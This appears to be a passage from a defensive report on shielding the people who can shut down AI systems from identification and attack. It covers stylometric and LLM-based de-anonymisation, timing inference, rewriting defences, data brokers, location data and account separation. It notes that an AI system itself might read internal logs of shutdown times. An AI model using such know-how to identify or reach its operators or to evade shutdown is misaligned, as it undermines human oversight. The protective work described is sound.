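An attacker can choose to name only the people the system is surest about, so none of this should reassure Ruth much. Lermen and colleagues calculated from a separate Reddit experiment that an attacker could keep precision at 90 percent even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, though recall would fall to about 9 percent. Most people would escape identification, but the attacker would still find those who had revealed the most about themselves.

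### People the attacker names by mistake

In the example, the adversary has the wrong name for 74 accounts. The people named may have no connection with shutdowns and no idea that anyone is looking for them. They can't meet a demand to stop or restart a system, and an attacker may not believe them when they say so, since an operator would say the same.

Wrong guesses are also likely to name people close to the real author. When Piper tested a friend's messages from a private chat channel, the model didn't recognise the friend but named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. If so, a wrong guess about Ruth's posts could easily name one of her co-authors, and the adversary would also learn which group to look at next.

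The company can't safely correct the mistake in public. If it announces that a colleague isn't an operator, it removes that person from the anonymity set, and a few more corrections could expose Ruth. It should refuse to confirm or deny anyone's role, and announce that policy before an incident so that a refusal doesn't look like an admission. It should also protect the person who has been named, whatever their job.

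### How silence reveals a shift

Timing can identify an operator even if her writing doesn't. Suppose one woman handles every shutdown at a company and never posts online during one. Each of her 399 colleagues has a 50% chance of posting during any given shutdown. An adversary who knows when the shutdowns happened can rule out everyone who posted during any of them.

The first shutdown leaves about 200 innocent colleagues on the list, and the second leaves about 100. After *n* shutdowns the expected number is 399 × 0.5<sup>n</sup>, which is 1.6 after eight shutdowns and 0.8 after nine. The chance that the operator is alone on the list is about 46 percent after nine shutdowns and 91 percent after 12.

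If each colleague is silent 90 percent of the time, the expected number becomes 399 × 0.9<sup>n</sup>, and the adversary needs 57 shutdowns to get it below one. Having more colleagues protects the operator far less than having quieter ones. With 3,999 colleagues who are each silent half the time, the adversary would need only 12 shutdowns instead of nine.

The calculation unrealistically treats each colleague's silence as independent. At 3 a.m. almost everybody in the same time zone is asleep, so a night-time shutdown rules out few people. The adversary also has to see most of what the employees do online. But posts aren't the only evidence, since a public record of someone's past work, like the one the agent used in the UK AI Security Institute's test, also shows when they have stopped working.

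A scheduled post that appeared during a shutdown would remove the operator from an adversary's list of suspects. But this trick is easy, and an adversary who suspected it could ignore scheduled posts or keep people on the list despite a few posts during shutdowns.

### Rotating staff and withholding times

Rotating the operators is a better defence, because no one person is then likely to be silent during every shutdown. Suppose Ruth is on call for a random quarter of the shutdowns. She is silent during all of those and half of the rest, or 62.5 percent of the total. The chance that she is silent during all nine shutdowns is 0.625<sup>9</sup>, about 1.5 percent, so the adversary will almost certainly rule her out.

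A more patient adversary could count how many shutdowns each person was silent for, instead of crossing people off. After 100 shutdowns, Ruth would have been silent for about 62 and an ordinary colleague for about 50. But among nearly 400 colleagues, about four would reach 62 by chance. Rotation makes the inference much slower and less certain, but a long enough record would still point towards the operators.

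The on-call pattern has to be irregular. If Ruth is on call every fourth week, the adversary can group the shutdowns by week of the cycle and test each group separately. Ruth is silent for every shutdown in her weeks, so nine of those would again leave fewer than one innocent colleague under suspicion on average.

The company can also withhold shutdown times. An adversary who doesn't know when a shutdown happened can't match it to anyone's silence, so all 400 people stay on the list. If the company publishes the times six months later, the shifts will have changed, and the adversary can't use the old times to find out who is on duty now.

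Delaying the report isn't enough to hide who the operators are, because old posts keep their timestamps and an adversary can compare them with the report once it comes out. The company should also make the published times less precise, for example by writing that it stopped a run "in the second week of October". Everyone stops posting for several hours at some point in a week, if only to sleep, so a date that vague doesn't rule anyone out.

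This works best for training runs and internal tests, which outsiders can't see. When a public service stops, its users know the time to the minute, so the company has to rely on rotation. Employees, and perhaps the AI system itself, can also read exact times in internal logs.

### Publishing less

Not publishing has the most straightforward evidence of any defence for writing. Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's posts in Reddit's main film forum with their posts in smaller ones. At 90 percent precision, they linked 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who discussed more films may also have been easier to recognise for other reasons, but the pattern fits the earlier experiment in which 16 comments were far more revealing than one. Not publishing should also remain effective as models improve,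 because it leaves them no post to analyse.

An attacker who wants to connect Ruth's two identities needs writing from both, so she can keep publishing research and give up the pseudonymous complaints. She would lose some sympathy from strangers, but talking privately with a colleague who already knows her role would be a safer substitute.

Starting a new account wouldn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into two parts a year apart, then tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. They found 67 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Deleting old posts may not help much either, because downloadable archives of Reddit comments, like those the researchers used, can outlast the originals.

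### Removing details and rewriting

An operator or her company sometimes needs to publish something, such as an account of a near miss. Removing names is the usual first step, but it isn't enough. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) tested several alternatives on interviews from the same Anthropic collection.

From 1,250 transcripts, the researchers selected 53 in which an AI agent had already found evidence of who was speaking. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often the speaker in an ordinary interview can be identified. The researchers altered each transcript in several ways, then had three AI models with web search try to identify the speaker again.

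The paper's own method, AURA, first asks a model with web search which details in a particular transcript could identify the speaker. Another model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then turns the altered passages into blanks, generates several ways to fill them, and picks the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe, it picks the one that keeps more of the content. In Ruth's case, "the hacking evaluation paged me twice on Tuesday" might become "my job sometimes wakes me at night".

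| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal of names and similar identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, with a brief instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, hiding a fixed list of eight attributes | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, adapting the list to each transcript | 0–7 | 72–76% |
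| Random word changes, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, different rewriting models. Adapting the list made a large difference. An unusual research method or combination of tools may reveal more than obvious details such as age, occupation and location, and a standard checklist would miss it.

Asking a chatbot to anonymise a text only once gives weaker protection. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief one, probably because they told the model to change as little of the text as possible. Someone who uses a careful-looking prompt could easily overestimate how well it protects them.

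### What the rewriting cost

The content scores count pairs of facts, one about the speaker's background and one about how the speaker uses AI. A pair counts only if a reader can still recover both facts. By that measure, the adaptive version of AURA lost about a quarter of the content, while removing names lost about 4 percent.

Most of the lost information was about the speakers' backgrounds. Adaptive AURA kept 96 to 98 percent of the facts about how people used AI, but only 70 to 75 percent of the facts about who they were. This suits an operator, since readers of an incident report rarely need to know where the responder studied. But they may need to know the exact tools and the order of events, which can identify a responder just as a research method can identify a scientist.

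Human raters also judged that 13 percent of AURA's rewritten passages introduced false information. An invented detail in a report about a dangerous system could mislead the people trying to prevent the next incident. Ruth's company should have someone who knows the facts check the rewritten version, and should keep the original for investigators.

Rewriting also means giving a model the unedited text, so an outside provider would receive the draft. AURA did about as well with open-weight models, which a company could run on its own machines.

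### Why stronger attackers may undo it

Li and colleagues tested their rewritten texts against particular attacks but offer no formal guarantee that the texts are safe. Results varied with the attacker, even on the same adaptive rewrites. Gemini 3 Flash identified zero to two speakers, while GPT-5.4-mini identified six or seven. Even zero out of 53 is statistically compatible with a true identification rate of nearly 7 percent.

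All three attacking models are already behind the best available. Wang and Luo's success rate rose from 34.6 to 56.4 percent when they used a stronger model in the last stage of the same method. A similar improvement could expose speakers whom AURA has protected so far. New information can also help an attacker, since a vague project description that fits dozens of people today may fit only one after a colleague mentions the project in a talk.

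The company can't recall a text once others have copied it, so the text has to withstand every attack for as long as the secret matters. The method that changes words at random offers a mathematical guarantee, but at its strictest setting the text it produced was useless to readers. The sensible response for Ruth is to rewrite what must be published and leave out any detail that would still be dangerous if the rewriting failed.

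### Disguising the style as well

Rewriting can disguise a person's style more easily than it hides what they know. Wang and Luo had a model paraphrase anonymous reviews into neutral academic English. This reduced the information that style gave an attacker trying to identify the reviewers by about 60 percent, but reduced the information from technical content by only about 3 percent. The reviewer's own paper was still among the top ten candidates for 49.7 percent of the reviews, down from 63.4 percent before rewriting. The attacker did not adapt to the rewriting, so one who did might do better.

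*Voice Under Revision* (2026) suggests why paraphrasing helps hide who wrote a text. It found that language models shift personal narratives in a consistent direction when they rewrite them. The biggest changes were in vocabulary and function words, which authorship tests often use to tell people apart.

However, a plain paraphrase leaves in much of what identifies the author. In Zhang and Zhang's test on a named suspect, it lowered the attacker's score only from 0.827 to 0.762. When they first identified the habits that had given the author away and told the model to change those, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing. This resembles AURA's advantage over a fixed checklist. In both cases, it worked better to attack the text first and then fix what the attack had used.

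Texts that look safe one at a time can still share a pattern, which is a further problem for anyone who publishes repeatedly. Ma and colleagues generate several rewrites of each post and choose among them as a set, so that two batches by the same person look less like each other and more like other people's writing. Their method reduced linkage as the number of posts grew. An operator who rewrites each post separately, perhaps with the same prompt each time, doesn't get this protection.

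### Publishing in the institution's name

A company can also publish under its own name or a team's, without naming the writers. Nobody seems to have tested how well this protects them, though indirect evidence suggests it may help a little to hide their style. Wang and Luo suggest that replies written on behalf of a team may carry a weaker personal signal than the individual replies in their data. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting texts towards the average style of a group of similar writers made individuals harder to identify.

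In that study, some methods that hid writers' identities better also removed more of their style. That loss matters to a student who wants an essay to sound like their own work, but hardly at all to a company that wants its incident reports to sound alike. The company therefore gives up little by using a strict house style and several editors.

A report published under the company's name can still identify a responder through its content. If it describes what the responder saw and thought at each step of a shutdown, and only three people could have been there, leaving off the name gives them little protection. The company should combine several people's accounts, describe what the team did, and leave out personal reasoning that the public doesn't need. The full version can stay in the decision log.

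The company can let writers keep more public credit by replacing their names with its own only on incident reports, shutdown procedures and other documents that reveal operational knowledge. Ruth can still sign her ordinary research, provided that colleagues who aren't operators publish similar work and help write the unsigned documents. If only operators wrote the unsigned documents, an adversary who recognised an author's style in one would know that the author was an operator.

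## Protecting homes, movements and workplaces

An adversary who has worked out that Ruth is an operator still has to find her. Public records connect her name to her home, and her phone, car and family leave traces of where she goes. Her team should first address the sources that a stranger can search in minutes for a few dollars, because every kind of attacker can use them.

### People-search sites

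Data brokers sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Some run people-search sites, where anyone can type in a name and get home addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives.

On June 14, 2025, a gunman killed Minnesota state legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband Mark at their home, and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette at theirs. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota announced in June 2026 that Vance Boelter had admitted the attacks (*Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*). He received two life terms plus 40 years, according to CBS News (*Vance Boelter set to make appearance in state court*).

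Officers found several notebooks in the car he had abandoned. According to an FBI affidavit (2025), they listed 11 people-search sites and the names of more than 45 officials, with Hortman's home address next to her name. *Minnesota lawmaker’s alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (The Record, 2025) reports that he had noted which sites were free and how much information about a person each one required, and had written that most American property records are public. At the plea hearing, prosecutors said he had researched addresses online and kept a list of the legislators' relatives (The Daily Record, 2026).

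The affidavit doesn't quite establish that he used people-search sites to find the homes, although EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, writes that court documents show this. 404 Media points out in *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killers Notebook* that the addresses were also on a campaign website and a legislative page. The Minnesota Star Tribune found it unclear which source he had used, and reported that the Legislature took down home addresses it had posted for years. Ruth's team should therefore search for her address before paying anybody to remove it, because a removal service won't find the copy on her old CV or her running club's contact page.

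Removal services charge from $19.99 to more than $1,000 a year to send opt-out requests on a customer's behalf. *Data Defense*, a 2024 Consumer Reports study, evaluated seven of them. The researchers searched 13 people-search sites for the details of 32 volunteers in California and New York. They opted four volunteers out by hand and signed the other 28 up for the services. Schneier (2024) quotes the main results in *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective*. The 28 people had 332 listings between them at the start, and only 117 (35 percent) were gone after four months. All 28 were still on at least one site.

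Opting out by hand worked better, but far from perfectly. Consumer Reports doesn't consider the results statistically significant, and four people are too few to show how much better it worked. A member of the Consumer Reports team later said the team hadn't had the time or money to check for new profiles after the first removals.

An attacker needs only one surviving copy of an address, so even a good removal rate can still leave someone exposed. If each of 13 sites independently had a 90 percent chance of removing Ruth's address, the chance that at least one still had it would be 1 − 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 75 percent.

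Some removal services sell bulk subscriptions to employers. A subscription for only Ruth and the 11 other operators would give an outside company a list of the people her employer is trying to hide. Her employer should offer removal to all its staff, or at least to the whole monitoring group.

### California's deletion platform

Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single free deletion request to every registered data broker through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency that runs DROP, puts the number of brokers at more than 650 in its *DROP FAQ* (2026). The form takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

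DROP turns each detail a person enters, such as an email address or phone number, into a hash, which is a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. Brokers download the codes, scramble their own records in the same way and delete the information that matches. Someone who knows the method could compute the code for every possible phone number and work out who is on the list. This shouldn't worry Ruth much, because hundreds of thousands of Californians are on the list and very few are operators.

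Brokers had to start processing deletion requests on August 1. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. For 99 percent of users, at least one broker had deleted information about them, and for 70 percent, 100 or more brokers had. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that there were more than 600,000 users by late November, and that the agency's director put the average at over 200 deletions per user.

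These figures are encouraging, but CalPrivacy relies on what brokers report, whereas Consumer Reports' researchers looked for people's details on the sites. The figures also count an advertising company that deletes Ruth's shopping habits the same as a people-search site that deletes her address. Nobody seems to have repeated the Consumer Reports test with DROP users. California law requires independent audits of brokers from 2028, and the first reports would be due that November under proposed rules described in Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026).

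A broker that ignores a deletion request faces a penalty of $200 per request per day, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. But DROP requests don't reach brokers that haven't registered. CalPrivacy penalised three companies in August and September for registering late or not at all, and the largest penalty was $116,490 (Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments*). DROP also doesn't cover information Ruth gave a company directly. If several people share an identifier, such as a family phone number, and the broker can't tell which of them made the request, it must stop selling their records but can keep them.

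Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026) describes two improvements that take effect on January 1, 2027. Brokers will have to repeat their deletions every 30 days instead of every 45, which matters because they keep acquiring new data. Californians will also be able to ask many ordinary businesses to delete information those businesses obtained from others.

If Ruth lives in California, she should file a request, manually opt out of the people-search sites that still list her, and have someone search again every month or two. If she lives elsewhere, she has to rely on manual requests, a paid service and whatever rights her state or country provides.

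### Property and voter records

Brokers don't have to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. In much of the United States, that includes homeowners' names, so a people-search site could lawfully keep listing Ruth's address.

Renting keeps her name out of the ownership records. If she wants to buy, she can sometimes do it through a trust or company whose name doesn't resemble hers. She would have to pay a lawyer, and the mortgage may be harder to arrange. Her name could still appear on a recorded loan document or in the company's registration. This works much better if the trust or company is the original buyer, because transferring a house she already owns leaves the old deed, with her name on it, in the archive.

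States differ in who may obtain the voter list and what they may use it for. Some let certain people keep their addresses off it, usually because of a documented threat or a particular job. If Ruth doesn't qualify, she could stay off the list only by not registering. It's not worth giving up her vote to remove one copy of an address that probably exists in several other places.

### Why anonymous phone data still identifies people

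Some phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies. The records include a mobile advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone without naming its owner, and sellers often call the data anonymous.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) tested how well removing names from phone records protects people's identities, using 15 months of records from 1.5 million people in a European country. Each record gave only the hour and the antenna that handled a call or message. The researchers picked a few records at random from one person's history, then checked whether anyone else's history contained the same combination of times and places. Four records were enough to single out 95 percent of people, and two singled out more than half.

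Blurring the data helped little. The share of people who were unique in the data fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce that share by only about a fifth (10<sup>−0.1</sup> is about 0.79).

The study measured how distinctive people's movements are but didn't identify them by name. An adversary would have to learn the four points from another source. Ruth's may be easy to find, because a conference programme gives the time and place of her talk and a colleague's photo shows her at dinner. Two sightings at her office would help the adversary less than two in different places. But once a set of points fits only one phone, the rest of that phone's location history shows where it is overnight.

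To stop her phone from producing the data, Ruth can refuse location access to apps that don't need it and turn off the advertising ID. This takes a few minutes and makes the phone somewhat less convenient to use. Before turning off the ID, she should copy it into her DROP request, because brokers may have filed her old records under it. In July, CalPrivacy (2026) reported that only a third of requests included any identifier for a phone, vehicle or television. Including the ID may not always work. Kelley Drye's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* predicts that brokers that use their own private advertising codes will report many requests as having no match.

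These settings don't affect the phone company, which has to know roughly where a phone is to connect its calls. Somebody who bribes an employee there or breaks into its systems could still follow her.

### Fitness apps and photographs

People who use fitness apps often publish their own routes. In January 2018, a global activity map from the app Strava turned out to show the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, even though the map contained no names. Soldiers were almost the only people using the app there. In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde used bodyguards' public workouts to trace the movements of the leaders they protected, including Emmanuel Macron and Joe Biden. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter did much the same with Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's guards in July 2025. In March 2026 Le Monde located France's aircraft carrier, the Charles de Gaulle, from a run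 a crew member recorded on board.

The leaders hadn't published anything. A running partner who uploads a route that starts at Ruth's front door could expose her in the same way.

She should make her account private and remove old routes, or stop using the app altogether, and not only for her on-call weeks. Some apps can hide the part of a route nearest to home, but if dozens of runs disappear at the edge of the same small circle, an attacker can tell which neighbourhood to search. If she goes private, she will lose some encouragement from friends, and she will still have to ask her running partners to do the same.

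A photo file can include the coordinates where the photo was taken, which Ruth can prevent by denying the camera access to her location. The picture itself is harder to deal with. A street sign or the view from a window may be enough to place it, and AI models can often estimate a location from less obvious details, so she should avoid posting pictures taken at or near home. If she has moved recently, she can ask property websites to take down the photos from the sale, because they could show an intruder the layout of the house.

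She might also ask a mapping service to blur her house in its street images. That hides the doors and windows but makes the house stand out from its neighbours, so it is probably only worth doing if an attacker already knows the street.

### Vehicles, cameras and the FBI official in Mexico City

Ruth can't opt out of street cameras, and her number plate is visible to any camera she passes. A modern car may also report its position to the manufacturer. She can turn off the car's data sharing, include the car's identification number in her DROP request, and park in a garage instead of on the street. Apart from the garage, these steps are cheap, but none of them hides the plate while she drives.

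The most serious published case combined cameras with phone data. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes an incident from 2018, when the FBI was investigating the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Someone connected to his cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and identified several of interest, including an FBI official. The hacker then used the official's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of its calls. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify people the official met. The case agent said the cartel then intimidated potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them.

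Much of this account comes from a single person with links to the cartel, so the technical details may be unreliable. But the broad sequence of events is plausible, and the inspector general treats the incident as a real compromise. The people who died were the official's contacts. If Ruth meets the other operators every month at the same restaurant, anyone following her could identify them too. The team should meet inside the company's building, or at larger gatherings that include colleagues who aren't operators.

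The audit also found that the FBI had prepared poorly for this kind of surveillance. In 2023 the FBI set up a group of senior officials to find its weaknesses, but the analysis the group gave the auditors was a single page of general questions, which the FBI later said was only an outline. The counterintelligence division had already written a much more detailed study of how such surveillance could affect a typical case. The FBI had restricted the study's circulation because the subject was sensitive, and the office leading the new review didn't know the study existed until the auditors asked about it. Ruth's company could easily make the same mistake if its security staff record a weakness in a compartment that the people responsible for fixing it can't access.

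The inspector general also recommended a clear line of authority for responding to such incidents. A small team could do this by naming one person who can pay for a new phone or a hotel room without waiting for approval.

### Relatives' accounts and the home itself

People-search sites list relatives, and the man who attacked the Minnesota legislators wrote down the names of family members. Even if Ruth has removed every trace of her address, her brother's public profile may show her birthday party in the garden.

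The company should offer Ruth's household and close relatives the same removal service, and pay for it. Ruth can ask them to make their accounts private and to keep her house out of their posts. She doesn't need to tell them that she is an operator, since the attack on Sam Altman's home is enough to explain why someone at an AI company would be careful. But her relatives never agreed to live with these precautions, and some will refuse. A teenager may reasonably think that a parent's job shouldn't decide what they can post. The company has to accept that some relatives will reveal information about her.

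The company should also plan for an attacker who finds the address anyway. Strong locks, an alarm and outdoor lighting work no matter how the address leaked, and the local police can often note in advance that calls from the house should be treated as urgent. A camera at the door helps too, but its recordings show when Ruth leaves and who visits, so she should store them at home if she can. The company might pay for these measures for every senior researcher who wants them.

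### Whether address-protection laws cover operators

In July 2020 a gunman came to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey responded with Daniel's Law. It lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and some child-protection staff, along with relatives in their household, demand that a business stop disclosing their home address and phone number. They can sue if the business doesn't comply within ten business days. Data brokers have challenged the law as a restriction on free speech.

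Working as an AI operator doesn't in itself qualify someone for this protection. Ruth could be covered if she lived with a relative in one of the protected professions, or had previously worked in one herself. The federal Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act protects federal judges and their families, so it doesn't help her either. The Record found in 2025 that the federal government and most states gave people in sensitive jobs no power to make brokers remove their details. A Vermont bill modelled on Daniel's Law had passed the state's House but stalled in its Senate.

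California's new protections are also limited to certain public roles. Fox Rothschild explains that from July 2027 public bodies must tell elected officials and judges about DROP. Their requests go through the same process as everyone else's, but government lawyers will be able to sue brokers on their behalf, and a court can award punitive damages for deliberate violations. Engineers at AI companies, government evaluators and appointed officials with the power to order a shutdown can use DROP but get none of the extra enforcement.

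No address-protection law seems to mention AI operators. Legislators could add them, but if the law covered only operators, Ruth would reveal her role to every data broker she asked to remove her address, and brokers sell personal information. Judges don't have this problem under Daniel's Law because their role is already public. A law for operators should therefore cover everyone who works at a large AI developer, or let a neutral body send requests without giving a reason. In this respect a general right like California's suits Ruth better, even though it is weaker.

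Many states also run address confidentiality programmes, which provide a substitute mailing address and sometimes keep the real one out of public records. They mainly serve victims of stalking and domestic abuse. An operator who has received threats may qualify, so the company's lawyers should check the eligibility rules in advance.

### Choosing where operators work

The hacker in Mexico City began by watching the door of a building with a well-known address. An AI company's headquarters is just as easy to find, so how much an observer can learn from outside depends on how the workplace is laid out.

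Suppose the company puts its 12 operators in a separate control room with its own entrance. Everyone who goes in is an operator or works with them, so an observer could photograph the whole team within a few weeks. If the operators instead share an entrance with 900 employees, only 1.3 percent of the people using it are operators.

Far fewer people come and go at night, so operators are easier to pick out. If 20 people arrive between 10 p.m. and midnight and three of them are operators starting a shift, someone who picks one at random has a 15 percent chance of picking an operator. If an alarm brings two responders in at 3 a.m., they may be the only people on the street. The company can schedule shift changes for 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., when the entrance is busy, but the night shift would then last 15 hours. If there is enough night work for customer-support or maintenance staff, having them start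 at the same late hour as the operators would be kinder.

Splitting the team across several buildings means that an observer has to watch all of them to see the whole team, and that a fire or an attacker at one site leaves the others working. It doesn't lower the proportion of operators among the people at each door. With six operators among 450 people at each of two sites, that proportion is still 1.3 percent.

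When staff are on duty remotely, the observer can't watch them arrive. But Ruth's home address becomes more valuable, because she would stop a system from there. Someone who forced their way in could make her dismiss an alarm without any colleague noticing, and a power cut could prevent her from acting on one.

| Arrangement | What an observer at the door can learn | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
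| Separate control room | Who nearly all the operators are | One attack can reach the whole shift | A dedicated site and guards |
| Shared building | Little by day, more at night | Late arrivals stand out | Night work for other teams, or long shifts |
| Several shared buildings | Part of the team at each | The same late arrivals at each site | Duplicate equipment and more handovers |
| Remote duty | Nothing about who is on duty | Operators are alone, at an address someone may find | Backup power and internet, and a second responder |

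For a company that mainly expects lone attackers and criminals, a shared building during the day and remote duty at night seem the best combination. Under a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's, a responder who had to drive to the office could spend most of that time on the road. At least two people in different homes should receive each night alarm, so that someone can still respond if an attacker reaches one of them.

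A company that expects a capable state to target its operators might reasonably choose the separate control room, because guards and colleagues in the same room may protect them better than obscurity would. The company would then need to provide secure transport, since an observer could follow operators home from the gate.

Operators lose the advantages of a shared building if a reserved parking space, a sign on the door or a food delivery to "the shutdown team" singles them out. A job advertisement could also reveal which office they use. Badge records and lobby camera footage show who comes in at night, so the company should protect them as carefully as the duty roster. An outside security firm often holds both, and its guards may recognise the night staff better than anyone else does.

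## Separating accounts, devices and communications

Even if Ruth's company makes her hard to pick out among 900 colleagues entering the building, her accounts and phone records can still expose her. If she sets up her shutdown account with the mobile number she once gave a conference organiser, anyone who sees both records can tell that they belong to one person, however carefully she writes. A payment card, a password-recovery address or a shared calendar can also link her accounts. So can a code-signing key, which programmers use to mark software as their own, if she signs both her public code and the company's shutdown scripts with it.

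An attacker can usually confirm that two accounts belong to the same person if they share a phone number, whereas a similar writing style only makes this more likely. Giving operators separate accounts, phones and cards can prevent such matches, but three exposed intelligence operations show how this separation can fail.

### Three links that exposed intelligence staff

Until about 2013 the CIA communicated with informants through websites that looked like ordinary news, sport or weather pages. Citizen Lab, a digital security research group at the University of Toronto, started from one such site and found 885 using public archives (*Statement on the fatal flaws*, 2022). The sites had similar code, and some had consecutive internet addresses registered to companies that apparently didn't exist. Iran and China had reportedly compromised the system around 2011, and press reports linked the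 breach to the deaths of more than two dozen sources in China.

Citizen Lab kept its list and full method private, partly because some sites led to people who might still work in intelligence. But by May 2025 an independent researcher had published 472 of the sites, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). Each site may have looked convincing by itself, but because they shared a template, finding one made it possible to find the others.

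Investigators in Milan linked a CIA team's phones through the calls between them. In February 2003 the team had abducted an Egyptian cleric from a street there and flown him to Egypt, where his captors tortured him. Police asked the phone companies for records from nearby towers, which included 10,718 SIM cards according to The Washington Times (2011). A few stood out because their users kept calling one another. A judge's order from the case, available in English as Tribunale di Milano (2017), counts 62 calls within the group that day, almost all very brief and most frequent around the time of the abduction. Nearly all the numbers went out of use soon afterwards.

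Police then traced the phones to hotels and compared the dates with the guest lists. In the ACLU's *What Happened in Italy*, the writer Steve Hendricks recounts that this produced about two dozen names. Most were aliases, but a few guests had given the hotels their frequent-flyer numbers. Two suspects' payment card numbers matched in 14 of 16 digits. According to the judge's order, police had not identified the users of two phones that travelled to the airbase, so a number with no other tie to its user could still offer some protection.

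A shared address in car registrations may have exposed a Russian military intelligence unit. In October 2018 the Dutch authorities named four men whom they accused of trying to hack the international chemical weapons watchdog for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The investigative group Bellingcat found one of them in a Russian car-registration database, where his 2011 record gave his unit's address (*305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach*, 2018). A search for that address returned 305 people, with their passport numbers and, in most cases, their mobile numbers. Their records named the unit, but Bellingcat left open whether all 305 belonged to it. Bellingcat's *Russian Vehicle Registration Leak Reveals Additional GRU Hackers* (2020) reports that similar records led to members of a second unit.

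False identities can also share a source. Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* (2018) found that two Russian agents' false-name passports had numbers only 26 apart. One of the agents had also given the GRU's headquarters as his address when he wired money abroad.

The websites and the Milan phones were partly separated from the people behind them, but the websites were too alike, and so were the phones. Ruth's company would repeat this mistake if it bought 12 phones on one day for 12 operators who only called each other. It should issue the same phones and types of account to all 60 monitoring researchers, so that recognising the batch doesn't reveal which of them are operators. If a phone cost $600 and its line $40 a month, the 48 extra phones would cost $28,800, plus $1,920 a month.

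### Role accounts

Each operator needs a new account under a role name, such as "Responder 7", for handling alarms and stopping systems. The company should create it without a photograph, personal phone number or recovery email address. An operator who forgets the password can go to a named security officer instead of having a reset link sent to a private email address.

Operators shouldn't share a role account. If three people used the same login, an investigator couldn't tell who had dismissed an alarm.

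The company's staff directory may reveal who the operators are even if they use separate accounts and devices. Many workplaces manage access through groups, and colleagues can often see who belongs to each one. A group called "shutdown-responders" with 12 visible members gives colleagues a list of the operators, so it needs a neutral name and a hidden membership list.

Ruth's ordinary work calendar shouldn't show her shifts, even as "busy" blocks that follow the roster. She can keep them in the role account's calendar, which should not sync to her personal phone or a family calendar. The company can sign shutdown scripts with a team key and privately record who approved each change. Ruth keeps her own key for her public code.

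### Dedicated devices, paging and voice contact

Ruth's duty phone should carry only alarms, stop commands and calls about them. RAND's level 3, which suits the roster, already bars personal devices from sensitive work. A phone without social media, shopping or fitness apps also gives advertising companies much less to collect.

The mobile carrier still knows roughly where the duty phone is. If the duty phone spends every night beside Ruth's own phone, someone with location records for both could link them. Leaving one phone at home when she is off duty helps only a little, and she needs both nearby when she is on call. Her company should accept this risk unless it expects an attacker who can get those records.

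A phone can still be identified after its SIM is changed. Phones and SIMs each have their own unique number, as the Southeast Missourian's *Purported CIA operatives left a trail of phone calls* explains. In the Milan case, someone put a new SIM in one of the abductors' phones about a year and a half later, and police recognised the handset, according to a *Corriere della Sera* article translated by Watching America. Ruth's company should destroy old duty phones instead of handing them to new staff.

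A page to someone on call needs only a job number, a level of urgency and an instruction to open the alarm. It shouldn't name the other people on call or show details on a locked screen. The company can also send routine maintenance alerts to a wider group through the same service, so that receiving a message from it doesn't identify someone as an operator.

Responders should speak to each other by dialing into a company conference line that other teams also use. If they ring each other directly, their call records will show a closed circle like the one in Milan. The line also helps protect against impersonation. If a caller claims to be an executive and tells Ruth to ignore an alarm, she can hang up and call the number stored in her duty phone. Recognizing the voice isn't enough to verify the caller, since AI tools can imitate it.

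### Authentication

A security key, a small device that proves who is logging in, is better than a texted code because it doesn't tie the account to a phone number. Most keys create a different credential for each account, so using one key for two accounts wouldn't normally reveal the link to an outsider. Ruth should still have a separate key for duty, so that losing her everyday key doesn't lock her out of the shutdown system.

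The operator's duty phone can stay signed in during a shift and require only a PIN or fingerprint to open the stop command. Dismissing an alarm or restarting a run can require the security key as well. This makes stopping the system easier than letting it continue, which fits a rule to stop when in doubt.

### Suppliers and billing

A paging supplier that knows who is on call, when and on what number effectively holds the duty roster. The company should give the supplier role names instead of people's names, and only the next few shifts. The company could keep the roster in-house by running its own paging service, but a small team might run it less reliably than a specialist.

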